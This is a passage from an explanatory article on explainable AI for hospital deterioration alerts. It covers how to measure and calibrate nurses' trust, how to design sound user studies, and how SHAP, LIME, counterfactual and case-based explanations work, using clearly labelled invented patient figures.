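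The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and an alpha this close to zero is very unusual for an established scale, so the result calls for caution. Mandatory use may have made the questions meaningless to nurses who had no choice, but careless answers, a poor translation or a scoring error could produce the same result. Jin and colleagues say their data cannot support strong claims about the cause. This is a reason for hospitals to try any questionnaire on a small group of their own nurses and check alpha before relying on the total score.

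A scale written for the clinical setting might work better. Sloss's *Adapting a scale to assess clinicians’ situational trust in AI* describes a plan to adapt six questions from research on self-driving cars for clinicians who use an AI early warning score. Situational trust is trust in the system under particular circumstances, so it fits cases where a nurse believes an alert about one patient but doubts an alert about another.

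Questionnaires meant to measure trust may also measure something else. Rosenbacke and colleagues include a study by Cabitza's group that used radiologists' confidence in their own readings as a proxy for trust, but a radiologist can be confident because she has decided to ignore the software.

### Checking whether trust is calibrated

A trust score cannot show calibration without a record of how well the system performs. One practical method is to ask nurses how many of the next ten alerts they expect to be right, then compare their answers with what happens. Researchers have to do this separately for situations in which the model performs well and those in which it performs badly. Suppose 90% of alerts are right for patients with complete observations and 50% for patients with gaps in the record, and the two groups produce equal numbers of alerts. Nurses who expect 70% in both groups are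 right about the overall average, but they trust the model too little for the first group and too much for the second. An explanation that showed the gaps could help them tell the two groups apart.

Researchers also call a model calibrated when its own percentages are accurate, but nurses can trust even such a model far too much.

### What a sound test needs

The test should begin with nurses deciding without the software. If the nurses in the invented example were right in 75 cases unaided, the software helped them with or without explanations. If they were right in 86, it made them less accurate both times, and comparing only the two aided scores, 84 and 82, would hide this. The unaided answers also show whether the advice changed the nurses' decisions. Agreement with the software does not show this, as Raees and Papangelis note, because the person might have made the same decision anyway.

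A study can isolate the effect of an explanation by comparing explained advice with the same advice unexplained. Comparing explained advice with no software at all mixes the effect of the explanation with that of the prediction. Nicolson's group therefore used three stages. Clinicians first made an estimate from the image alone, then at least 24 hours later with the model's estimate, and after at least another 24 hours with the explanation as well. But everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice could account for some of the change by the third stage. The researchers suggest that practice may explain part of the rise in confidence. Randomly assigning nurses to see advice with or without explanations would avoid this problem.

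Asking a nurse for her own estimate before showing her the advice may lead her to defend that estimate. It also differs from practice on the ward, where the alert often comes before she has formed an opinion. A hospital could test whether the order matters by asking half the nurses for a first answer and giving the others the advice immediately.

Some of the advice in the test must be deliberately wrong, because an accurate model makes too few mistakes in a short test to show how nurses respond to them. The Australian interviews described earlier included no incorrect advice. The planted errors should resemble real ones, such as an estimate raised by a loose heart rate sensor or one that ignores kidney failure. For safety, the test should use simulated cases. Experienced clinicians should agree on the right decision for each case beforehand, so that hindsight doesn't affect how the nurses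 are scored.

The number of participants a study needs depends on what it measures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correct decisions from 84% to 82%, a study would need about 5,500 decisions in each condition, by the standard calculation for comparing two percentages. To detect a rise from 40% to 70% in the share of wrong recommendations that nurses follow, it would need only about 40 wrong recommendations in each condition. Both figures assume independent decisions, but decisions by the same nurse are not independent, so the real numbers are higher, and 40 decisions from four nurses would mostly describe those four. Even so, a study that is too small to detect a change in overall accuracy can still detect the large increase in over-reliance that caused it.

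The participants should be nurses doing the task the hospital is buying the software for. In *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025) recommend that evaluations in medicine use real experts doing real tasks, despite the expense. Testing laypeople on simplified tasks costs less, but they cannot notice when a respiratory rate doesn't fit the patient.

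### What researchers have measured so far

Few studies meet these standards. Rosenbacke's group searched in March 2023 for experiments and surveys on explanations and clinicians' trust, and only ten of the 778 papers they screened qualified. Explanations raised trust in five studies, had no effect or an unclear effect in three, and had mixed effects in two. Every study had at least a moderate risk of bias. Samples ranged from two to 295 physicians, though one study did not report its size. None of the sample descriptions mentions nurses.

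Counting the positive results overstates the evidence. In one of the five, 70% of participants agreed that explanations had increased their trust, which records their opinion of the effect rather than measuring it. Naiseh and colleagues, whose results were mixed, came closer to measuring whether trust was warranted. They found that explanations made clinicians readier to accept recommendations but did not help them identify the incorrect ones, the same pattern as in the invented table. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, none of the ten studies tried to establish what level of trust would be right.

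A larger review shows that researchers continued to concentrate on attitudes. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, found 82 user studies in a search from May 2024. Of these, 41 were purely quantitative, ten purely qualitative and 31 mixed. About 30 measured trust and only two measured reliance. The figure for reliance makes the neglect look worse than it is, because the review defines reliance narrowly, as willingness to hand control to the machine. Under another heading it lists ten studies of whether users changed their answers or agreed with the system, and 23 studies measured user performance.

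Most studies used their own questionnaires and almost none reused earlier questions, so their trust scores are difficult to compare. Only one measured whether the explanation matched the model's reasoning, so in nearly all of them participants could have been praising an unfaithful explanation. The average study had 34.5 participants, but 21 of the 41 quantitative studies had 16 or fewer, and only six of those 21 listed this as a limitation. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues advise researchers who can recruit only a handful of clinicians to interview them thoroughly instead, which is also good advice for a single ward.

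Gambetti and colleagues found much the same in 31 evaluations, which typically had fewer than 25 clinicians. They considered only highly ranked journals and conferences, so small samples are common even there. More than 80% of the studies used post-hoc methods that work with any model, so there is much less evidence about inherently interpretable models. They concluded that explanations generally improve trust and diagnostic confidence, but this finding applies mainly to post-hoc methods and does not show that the trust was deserved.

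Studies that measure reliance mostly recruit novices. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance with behavioural data, and 20 of them used novices. The settings were mostly education, business and leisure. Explanations and other interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Researchers had not agreed on a common measure. Since studies with clinicians mostly measure self-reported trust instead, a hospital will seldom find a published result that it can apply directly to its own nurses.

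## Explaining a prediction by the weight of each measurement

Feature attribution would show the nurse how much the invented patient's breathing, blood pressure and pulse each contributed to the 18%. It is one of the best-known kinds of explanation for medical models. Its output looks like simple arithmetic, but the numbers depend on several choices that developers have to make first.

### Sharing out fourteen percentage points

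The ward average is 4% and the patient's estimate is 18%, which leaves 14 percentage points to explain. Suppose the model uses only his respiratory rate (R), systolic blood pressure (B) and heart rate (H). The table shows the risk we would expect the model to estimate if it had only some of his readings. All figures are invented.

| Readings the model has | Expected risk |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
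| R | 9% |
| B | 6% |
| H | 5% |
| R and B | 14% |
| R and H | 11% |
| B and H | 8% |
| R, B and H | 18% |

Respiratory rate raises the estimate by five points, from 4% to 9%, if it comes first, but by ten points, from 8% to 18%, if it comes last. This is because in this model fast breathing raises the estimate more when the blood pressure is low and the pulse is fast. The economist Lloyd Shapley addressed the same problem in 1953 for players who win more together than separately and must divide their winnings. He averaged each player's contribution over every order in which the players could join.

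| Order | R adds | B adds | H adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, B, H | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| R, H, B | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| B, R, H | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| B, H, R | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| H, R, B | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| H, B, R | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 7.33 | 4.33 | 2.33 |

The three averages add up to 14. The general formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

share of input i = sum over every set S of the other inputs of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

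Here n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set S, and v(S) is the expected risk when the model has only the inputs in S. The factorials give the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For respiratory rate, the calculation is 1/3 × 5 + 1/6 × 8 + 1/6 × 6 + 1/3 × 10 = 7.33.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applies this idea to machine learning under the name SHAP. It proves that Shapley values are the only shares that meet three conditions. The shares must add up to the prediction, an absent input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall if developers change the model so that the input counts for more. The proof assumes that we know what the model would predict without a given input. There are several ways to decide that, so one patient can have several sets of Shapley values.

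Even a correct share is easy to misread when shown as a percentage. Respiratory rate accounts for 52% of the points above the average (7.33 of 14), but only 41% of the whole estimate. A display that shows points and the starting average avoids this confusion.

### What SHAP has to approximate

Three inputs make eight combinations, which are easy to calculate. For a user study in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) trained a deterioration model with 55 inputs, which make about 36 quadrillion combinations. SHAP software therefore either estimates the shares by running the model on a sample of combinations or uses shortcuts that work only for particular types of model.

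The software also has to approximate the prediction without a given reading, since most models cannot run with one missing. Lundberg and Lee define this prediction as the model's average over patients who share the readings that are present. Few past patients match on several readings at once, so developers often fill the gap with values from other patients, whether or not they resemble this one. This treats the readings as independent, although vital signs are related. The software may combine the patient's systolic pressure of 104 with another patient's diastolic pressure of 110, which is impossible because diastolic pressure is the lower of the two. The share of the prediction assigned to each of his readings then depends partly on how the model handles impossible combinations.

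### LIME

The other widely used method is LIME. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it, and it is designed to explain any model without access to the model's workings. LIME makes copies of the patient's record, leaving some readings out of each, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a simple formula that adds a fixed number of points for each reading present and matches the model's outputs as closely as possible, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the real record. LIME presents these points as its explanation. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

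For the invented patient, we can treat the eight figures in the first table as the model's outputs and halve a copy's weight for each reading it lacks. The best-fitting formula starts at 1.2% and adds 8.1 points for respiratory rate, 5.1 for blood pressure and 2.8 for heart rate. The total is 17.2%, slightly below the model's 18%, because a formula that only adds cannot fully capture readings that reinforce one another. If all eight copies count equally, the three contributions become 7.25, 4.25 and 2.25 points. LIME's designers chose their weights by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee later showed that one particular set of weights makes LIME's formula produce Shapley values.

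With more inputs, LIME has to pick its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same patient can give different lists. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that LIME's explanations can vary greatly and reports that SHAP was more stable in a test on artificial data. A nurse who reopens an alert might see the reasons in a different order even though nothing about the patient has changed. Developers can prevent this by making the software pick the same copies every time, but this doesn't make the list more accurate.

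### What would have prevented the alert

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactual explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In its example, a loan applicant learns that she was refused because her income was £30,000 and would have been accepted if it had been £45,000. The paper also applied the method to a model of diabetes risk, where one woman's score would have been 0.51 if her insulin level two hours into a glucose test had been 154.3.

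Suppose the ward's software raises an alert at 10% and can replace a reading only with the ward's typical value. Suppose too that the model gives the same estimate for a typical reading as the first table shows for a missing one. With a typical respiratory rate of 18, the patient's estimate would be 8% and there would be no alert. A typical blood pressure alone would leave him at 11%, and a typical heart rate alone at 14%, but the two together would bring him to 9%. The same alert therefore has two counterfactuals, one that changes respiratory rate and one that changes both blood pressure and heart rate.

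Wachter and colleagues choose between counterfactuals by distance. They divide each change by how much that reading usually varies between patients and add up the results. If respiratory rate usually varies by 2, the change from 24 to 18 has a distance of 3. If blood pressure and heart rate each usually vary by 10, changing them to typical values of 124 and 76 has a distance of 2 + 3.2 = 5.2. The software would therefore show the nurse the change in respiratory rate. Wachter and colleagues point out that the nearest counterfactual is not always the most helpful and that several may serve people better.

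If the alert depends on one reading of the patient's breathing rate, the nurse can count his breaths again before she calls anyone. But software that searches for the smallest change can propose absurd values. When Wachter and colleagues tried a crude measure of distance on law school data, one counterfactual gave a student a grade average of −1.6. Limiting each value to the range in the training data prevents this, but still allows implausible combinations of ordinary values.

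### What the numbers do not mean

The 7.33 points do not mean that fast breathing is making the patient worse. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2023) lists the inability to infer causes as a limitation of both SHAP and LIME. Wachter and colleagues also leave causal relationships out of their counterfactuals, and say that clinicians choosing a treatment may need an accurate causal model instead.

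An opioid would lower the estimate by slowing the patient's breathing, but if he has pneumonia, he would be in no less danger and possibly in more. So "With a respiratory rate of 18 there would have been no alert" describes how the software behaves, though a tired nurse could easily read 18 as a target. A small contribution to the estimate isn't reassuring either. Heart rate added only 2.33 points, but a pulse of 108 may be the first sign of bleeding.

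The shares also depend on the baseline, which is the patient or group the software compares the patient with. A simpler invented model adds one percentage point to its estimate for each breath a minute and a quarter of a point for each heartbeat a minute. In such a model, an input's Shapley share is its weight multiplied by the patient's difference from the baseline average. Against a ward average of 18 breaths and 76 beats, the patient's breathing contributes 6 points and his pulse 8. Against other patients two days after surgery, who average 19 breaths and 92 beats, his breathing contributes 5 points and his pulse 4. The estimate is 18% both times, but the largest contribution changes from his pulse to his breathing.

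Both baselines are valid. Comparing this man with the ward helps to explain why the software flagged him and not the patient in the next bed, while comparing him with surgical patients takes account of what is normal after an operation. A third option would be to compare him with his own readings from the night before, so that the shares explained why his estimate had risen. This comes closest to the trends that nurses in the Australian interviews wanted. The nurse needs to see on the screen which baseline the hospital has chosen.

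### Why two methods disagree

The methods give different results partly because they measure different things. Occlusion-1, a simpler method than SHAP, changes one reading at a time to its baseline value and records how far the estimate falls. Under the same assumptions as before, it gives yet another set of figures for the invented patient.

| Method | R | B | H | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 7.33 | 4.33 | 2.33 | 14 |
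| LIME, with halved weights | 8.1 | 5.1 | 2.8 | 16 |
| Occlusion-1 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 21 |

Occlusion-1's total is too high because the method counts the joint effect of several readings once for each reading involved. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a much larger excess. A fictitious 65-year-old woman who smokes and has trouble swallowing has an estimated 31.9% risk of cancer of the stomach or gullet, but the six contributions on her chart add up to about 108 percentage points. Each contribution correctly shows how the estimate would change if only that factor were different, but a reader who takes them for shares of the 31.9% will be confused.

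The three methods rank the invented patient's readings in the same order, but they may not do so when inputs are related. Suppose the model in the earlier example, which responds to how often nurses take observations, uses nothing else. It gives 18% to patients they observe frequently and 2% to the rest. If one patient in eight is under frequent observation, the average estimate is 4%. If half of all patients breathing at 24 are under frequent observation, the average for that group is 10%. For a patient who is breathing at 24 and frequently observed, the estimate is 14 points above the overall average. Lundberg and Lee's definition attributes 3 of those points to respiratory rate, although the model never uses it. The shortcut that treats inputs as independent attributes none. Both calculations are called SHAP, but a nurse would see respiratory rate on only one of the two lists.

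In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how much six methods disagreed in practice. One model, a neural network trained on the records of defendants with COMPAS scores, had only seven inputs. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked some defendants' inputs in broadly opposite orders. The methods disagreed more on credit data with 20 inputs, and more still on news articles, where every word is an input. LIME and one version of SHAP agreed closely on photographs, so disagreement is not inevitable. None of the data came from patients, but a ward model with 55 inputs probably has more in common with the credit data than with a three-reading example.

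Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had often encountered such disagreements. In a separate survey, the researchers showed conflicting explanations to people who work with these methods and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. A hospital should therefore ask its supplier why it chose its explanation method, rather than assume it had a good reason.

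### Checking whether an explanation is faithful

The Shapley method forces the shares to add up to the prediction, so an exact total shows only that the software did the sum correctly. LIME is easier to check because developers can compare its formula with the model's own outputs. For the invented patient, the formula differs from the model's output by 0.8 points on his original record and by 2.8 on a copy with no readings. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users an estimate of how closely the formula matches the model, which could warn a nurse that the explanation for one patient is poorer than usual.

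Another check is to replace the top-ranked input and see whether the prediction changes more than when a lower-ranked one is replaced. The invented patient's explanation passes, because the estimate falls by ten points when his respiratory rate is replaced, seven when his blood pressure is and four when his heart rate is. But these drops are exactly the Occlusion-1 figures, so the test favours methods that work like Occlusion-1. It also runs the model on the same improbable patients that cause trouble for SHAP.

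Developers can avoid such patients by removing the top input from the data and retraining the model. If accuracy drops sharply, the input mattered. However, the hospital needs an explanation of the model it bought, and retraining produces a different model. The new model may also use how often nurses take observations in place of respiratory rate, so accuracy hardly drops even though the original model relied heavily on respiratory rate. Krishna and colleagues add that people often use these explanations because they have no access to the model, in which case they cannot retrain it.

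A stricter test uses a model whose workings are known. Developers could apply the explanation method to the three-item point score from the first section and see whether it recovers the three items. If it doesn't, the method should not be used on a ward. Even a method that passes may fail on a black box, where nobody has the right answer to compare it with. Krishna and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers manipulated explanations from LIME and SHAP to hide what a model was doing, so a hospital that suspects that a model is biased should test its predictions on different groups of patients as well.

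The case for attributions is stronger when developers use them to find faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a model that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. In a hospital, the equivalent would be a deterioration model that relied on a patient's identification number. Accuracy figures would not reveal the fault if the test data contained the same pattern. An explanation can raise this suspicion without being right about every patient, and developers can confirm it by other means.

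### What clinicians do with attributions

Clinicians tend to like SHAP charts. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular professionals praised the coloured bars for giving them a quick overview. Several found the axis and units unclear at first, and one said they did not know what a SHAP value was. Some wanted normal ranges on the chart. For the invented patient, the chart could include a line such as "Respiratory rate 24 (usual range 12 to 20): raised the estimate most".

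*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), an experiment in npj Digital Medicine, tested whether more explanation changes what clinicians decide. It recruited 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. For each written case, they made a decision, saw the software's advice and decided again. The advice came as a result alone, a result with a SHAP chart, or a result with a SHAP chart and a clinical interpretation. Every participant saw six cases in each format, and the researchers varied the order of the formats.

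The weight of advice runs from 0, for ignoring the software, to 1, for adopting its answer. It averaged about 0.5 with the result alone, 0.6 with SHAP and 0.7 with SHAP plus the clinical interpretation. Across the same three conditions, average trust scores rose from 25.8 to 28.9 to 31.0, and usability scores rose from 60 to 69 to 73 out of 100. The weight of advice rose most among senior doctors, from 0.34 to 0.57 to 0.73. In surgical departments, it was 0.48, 0.50 and 0.58, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

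The experiment measured how far clinicians accepted the advice, but did not test whether their decisions were correct. If the advice in a case had been wrong, the clinical interpretation would have done the most harm. The third format also contained everything in the second, so the experiment cannot show whether clinicians need the SHAP chart once they have the interpretation. This text may include medical reasoning that the model did not use in its calculation, and the risk is greater when a language model writes the interpretation. The study describes its participants as surgeons and physicians and does not mention nurses.

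Rago and colleagues compared the effects of an explanation's content and its format. Their participants were 94 members of the public and 69 medical students, none recruited as nurses. Everyone read four fictitious cases, each with a cancer risk estimate and an explanation. Two cases had a SHAP chart and the other two had an Occlusion-1 explanation, which half the participants saw as a chart and half as sentences. One sentence, for example, stated how much heavy smoking had raised the risk compared with not smoking.

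On a scale from 0 to 10, the public rated their understanding of the sentences 0.80 points higher than that of the SHAP chart, and the students rated it 0.67 points higher. The Occlusion-1 chart had no clear advantage over the SHAP chart in understanding. Rago and colleagues conclude that format often matters more than content. This is plausible for the public, who also reported understanding Occlusion-1 better as sentences than as a chart. The students showed no such difference. They trusted the Occlusion-1 chart more than the SHAP chart, but the sentences had no clear advantage in trust. The researchers did not test a SHAP explanation in sentences because they could not find a fair way to write one, so the study cannot fully separate the effects of format and content.

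These ratings measure liking and perceived understanding. The study also asked participants to choose the correct definition of the explanation's percentages from four options. Only the students did reliably better than guessing, and only for Occlusion-1, where about 39% chose correctly, compared with 25% expected by chance. Participants made no clinical decisions in the study, so the results do not show whether misunderstanding the percentages would have affected such decisions. Rago and colleagues cite a study by Nagendran's group in which clinicians' reported understanding of explanations was unrelated to how much the explanations influenced them.

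The study by Brown and colleagues included nurses and used a task very close to the one in this invented case. Its model estimated the risk that a ward patient would die or go to intensive care within 24 hours. Thirty-nine nurses and physicians from two American academic health systems considered five synthetic high-risk patients. For each patient, they saw an attribution, a counterfactual and a rule ("if lactate is above 1.4 and respiratory rate is above 20..."), in random order. The attributions came from Integrated Gradients, which adds up how the prediction changes as the inputs move from a baseline to the patient's values. Because this is a different method from SHAP, the results do not directly apply to SHAP.

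Participants rated from −2 to +2 whether each explanation had increased their trust in the prediction. Attributions averaged 0.54, counterfactuals 0.37 and rules 0.30. Attributions also scored highest for understanding. These differences were small and were no longer statistically significant when participants rated each type as a whole at the end. Before and after each explanation, participants also ranked the five readings that best indicated the patient's risk. They changed 0.81 rankings on average after an attribution, 0.68 after a rule and 0.54 after a counterfactual.

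Brown and colleagues recommend making attributions the main explanation and adding other types, and 18 of the 39 participants wanted to see the types together. This is reasonable as a finding about preference, but the study had no correct answer against which to judge a changed ranking and never asked participants what they would do for the patient. All five patients were high-risk cases that an expert clinician had checked, so the study did not test whether an attribution helps anyone notice a false alarm. Participants also never saw a prediction without an explanation, so the ratings compare explanations only with one another.

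The physicians considered explanations more important after using them, but the nurses' opinion did not change. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses follow protocols more often, so explanations can influence fewer of their decisions. The list of contributing readings may also have added little to what the nurses had already seen in the chart. The study did not test either possibility, but the second, if true, would be a reason to offer nurses information that is not in the patient's record, such as what happened to similar patients.

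## Building an explanation from similar past patients

A case-based explanation is easier to interpret than a Shapley value because each earlier patient it shows either deteriorated or didn't. But somebody has to decide which earlier patients count as similar, and that decision can change what the nurse sees.

### Retrieve, reuse, revise, retain

Case-based reasoning began as a way for software to solve problems, and researchers only later used it to explain other software. Begum (2011), in *Case Based Reasoning Systems in the Health Sciences*, traces it to work by Schank and Abelson at Yale in 1977 and dates the first medical systems to the late 1980s. The usual description of the method is the four-step cycle in Aamodt and Plaza's *Case-Based Reasoning* (1994). The software retrieves the stored cases most like the new one, reuses their solutions, revises the result after someone tests it,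 and retains the finished case for future use.

A stored case normally contains a problem, a solution and the result. For a ward patient, these could be his readings at a particular hour, what staff did about them, and whether he deteriorated in the next 24 hours.

Reuse often means adapting an old solution. *The clinical implications and interpretability of computational medical imaging (radiomics)*, a review of research on brain tumours, describes a radiotherapy planning system that retrieves an earlier patient's plan and changes the number and angles of the beams. Adaptation improved the system's success rate by 29%. However, the developers concentrated on matching the number of beams, while medical physicists judge a plan by how evenly it spreads the dose.

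A deterioration display retrieves earlier patients and reuses their outcomes as evidence about the present one, rather than adapting an earlier plan. The nurse revises the assessment when she examines the patient, and the hospital may retain his case by adding it to the collection.

People reason in a similar way. *Explainable Case-Based Reasoning* (Schoenborn, Weber and colleagues, 2021) describes how we search our memories for similar situations, recall what we did and how it turned out, and give some characteristics more weight than others. A nurse who says that this man reminds her of a patient who bled last month is reasoning this way. Her memory may include details missing from the record, such as the earlier patient's colour and slow answers. She may also remember the patients who collapsed better than the many who recovered, while software can count both. *How Case-Based Reasoning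 Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) notes that researchers often call case-based reasoning naturally transparent because experts reason from precedents, but have not always tested this claim thoroughly with users.

### Finding the patients most like him

Retrieval needs a number for how alike two patients are. A simple one is

similarity = 1 − sum over the readings of (weight × difference / range)

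The range puts the readings on a common scale. Here it is 20 for respiratory rate and 100 for both systolic blood pressure and heart rate. The weights add up to 1 and determine how much each reading counts.

The invented patient has a respiratory rate of 24, a blood pressure of 104 and a heart rate of 108. Past patient A, also invented, had a respiratory rate of 26, a blood pressure of 100 and a heart rate of 112. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for these measures, A's similarity is 1 − (0.5 × 2/20 + 0.3 × 4/100 + 0.2 × 4/100) = 0.930. The table gives the results for five past patients, and the last column uses a second set of weights.

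| Past patient | Respiratory rate / blood pressure / heart rate | Outcome | Similarity, weights 0.5/0.3/0.2 | Similarity, weights 0.2/0.6/0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 / 100 / 112 | Deteriorated | 0.930 | 0.948 |
| B | 22 / 110 / 104 | Stable | 0.924 | 0.936 |
| C | 24 / 124 / 98 | Stable | 0.920 | 0.860 |
| D | 28 / 96 / 116 | Deteriorated | 0.860 | 0.896 |
| E | 16 / 120 / 80 | Stable | 0.696 | 0.768 |

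With the first weights, the three nearest patients are A, B and C, one of whom deteriorated. With the second, which emphasise blood pressure, D replaces C, and two of the three deteriorated. The nurse would see twice the risk, although every reading and outcome is the same. A smaller change in the weights would have the same effect. If heart rate keeps its weight of 0.2, D replaces C once the weight for respiratory rate drops below about 0.31.

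The formula also ignores the direction of a difference. A and D were worse than the invented patient on all three readings, B was better on all three, and C was no worse on any. The summary "One of three similar patients deteriorated" leaves out this pattern, but a nurse could spot it quickly if the display also showed the readings.

### Who chooses the weights

Developers may set the weights themselves, ask clinicians, or calculate them from data. They also choose the range that each difference is divided by, which acts as a second weight. Dividing blood pressure differences by 50 instead of 100 has the same effect as doubling the weight for blood pressure.

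A larger choice is which readings to compare. Pradeep, Caro-Martínez and Wijekoon (2025), in *Empowering Explainable Artificial Intelligence Through Case-Based Reasoning*, distinguish similarity measures that use one property of a case, a selected few, or all that are available. They consider measures that use all the properties more accurate but harder to follow. A nurse on a ward can check at a glance whether two patients match on three readings, but not on 55.

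The best way to choose the weights is to test them. Developers can try different sets on past patients, keep the set whose nearest neighbours best predict the outcomes, and confirm the result on patients they held back. Clinicians should then review some of the matches, because weights that predict well on average can still pair a man recovering from bowel surgery with a woman in heart failure.

Pradeep and colleagues also suggest adjusting the weights in response to users' feedback. This could make the retrieved cases more relevant, but it is risky. A nurse who already believes that the patient is in danger would probably find D in the table more relevant than C, and a system that learned from her preference would start to confirm her belief. It is safer for developers to treat her feedback as a reason to test new weights than to let the system adjust them automatically.

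Weights cannot make up for information missing from the record. Dodge (2022), who argues against case-based explanation in *Position*, points out that leaving out a feature can completely change which patients are nearest to each other. For example, patient C is the closest of the five to the invented patient on respiratory rate alone, but the furthest away on blood pressure alone. Pain, colour and alertness could change the order again. Missing information affects every kind of explanation, but Dodge expects case-based explanations to be worst affected because they rely entirely on distance.

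### When the cases are the model

Some systems make their predictions by comparing cases. The simplest is the k-nearest-neighbour model, which finds a fixed number, k, of the most similar patients and predicts from their outcomes. With k set to three and the first weights, its estimate for the invented patient would be one in three. A display of A, B and C with their similarities and the weights would be completely faithful, because nothing else went into the estimate. This kind of case-based model meets Rudin's condition for interpretability.

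Simple neighbour models can miss patterns that a neural network would find, so researchers have tried to combine the two. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) proposes a network that converts each record into a short list of numbers and predicts from the outcomes of all the training cases, giving closer cases more weight. *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor* also aims to combine the two approaches, and networks that compare an image with learned prototypes are closely related.

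These hybrids are faithful in a more limited sense. The cases do produce the prediction, but the network computes their similarity in a way nobody can interpret. A short display can also leave out much of the calculation. If the estimate used all five patients in the table, weighted by similarity, it would be 41%, and A, B and C would contribute only 64% of the total weight. In a collection of 20,000 patients, the three on the screen might contribute almost none.

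### Cases fetched to explain another model

Most displays of similar patients would have to work differently, because few models make their predictions by comparing cases. Dodge estimates from 2021 figures that nearest-neighbour models made up at most 3.3% of submissions to Kaggle, a site that runs machine learning competitions. For any other type of model, the software has to find similar cases after the prediction is made, and they may have little to do with it. Suppose the black-box model that produced the 18% relies mainly on blood pressure, but the display selects patients using the first set of weights. It would show the nurse patient C, although patient D is a much better match on what the model used.

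Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999), in *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, proposed using the trained model itself to measure how similar two patients are. Their example, as Keane and Kenny describe it, was a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. Such a network turns a patient's data into a set of intermediate values before it makes its prediction, and the method treated two patients as similar if these values were close. The matched cases therefore reflect the model's own calculation more closely, but a nurse may not see why the software matched two patients whose charts look different. The paper gave no detailed results and no user trial.

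At about the same time, a Korean group instead extracted weights from the network and used them in an ordinary similarity formula. One of their methods sets a reading to zero for each training patient in turn and averages how much the prediction changes, which gives a single set of weights for all patients. In Ireland, Nugent and Cunningham's *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems* (2005) calculated separate weights for each new case. According to Keane and Kenny, it fitted a simple formula to the black box's answers on altered copies of the case, as LIME did a decade later, and used the formula's coefficients as weights.

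LIME's contributions for the invented patient, scaled to add up to 1, are roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Using these as weights retrieves past patients A, B and C. The retrieved cases are only as good as LIME's attributions, so if a second run gave different weights, the nurse might see different patients.

Weights calculated for each patient seem preferable to a single set for all patients, since blood pressure may matter more for one person than for another, but the evidence is divided. The Korean group found that patient-specific weights worked markedly better, while Keane and Kenny report later tests in which LIME did not do appreciably better than a single set.

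Keane and Kenny call these pairings twin systems. A neural network makes the prediction, and a separate case-based system explains it, using the same data and weights taken from the network. They say that for the explanation to work, the network must be reasonably accurate, the weights must reflect what the network does, the retrieved cases must not relate to the new one in too complicated a way, and the user must know enough to see the connection. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) describes a refinement that matches cases on how much each feature contributed to the prediction, so the retrieved cases tend to have the same predicted result and similar reasons for it.

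Twins can expose faulty training data. In one of Keane and Kenny's examples, a network misread a handwritten 6 as a 0, and the retrieved training images looked like 6s but were labelled 0. A ward model might similarly have learned from planned transfers to intensive care that were wrongly recorded as emergencies. If a false alert retrieved several of those patients, a nurse could recognise the mistake, whereas a list of contributing readings would look normal.

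Developers can check a twin by running both halves on many patients and comparing their estimates. The more often the case-based half matches the network, the stronger the evidence that it represents the network. Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations still applies to patients for whom the two halves disagree.

The patients who most resemble this one may not be the ones who most affected the prediction. Pradeep and colleagues describe influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if the developers removed one training case. In the three-neighbour model, A is the most similar patient, but removing A brings in D, who also deteriorated, so the estimate stays at one in three. Removing either B or C, who were both stable, doubles it to two in three.

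Dodge concludes that case-based explanations are a bad idea for anything except nearest-neighbour models and their close relatives. That is fair when the cases are presented as the model's reasons, but a nurse can also use them as evidence about the patient. If nine of 50 earlier patients with similar readings deteriorated, that is worth knowing however the model reached its prediction. For this purpose, the similarity measure has to be clinically sensible but doesn't have to match the model. An honest heading would then be "Earlier patients with similar readings" rather than "Why the model gave 18%".

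### How many patients to show, and which

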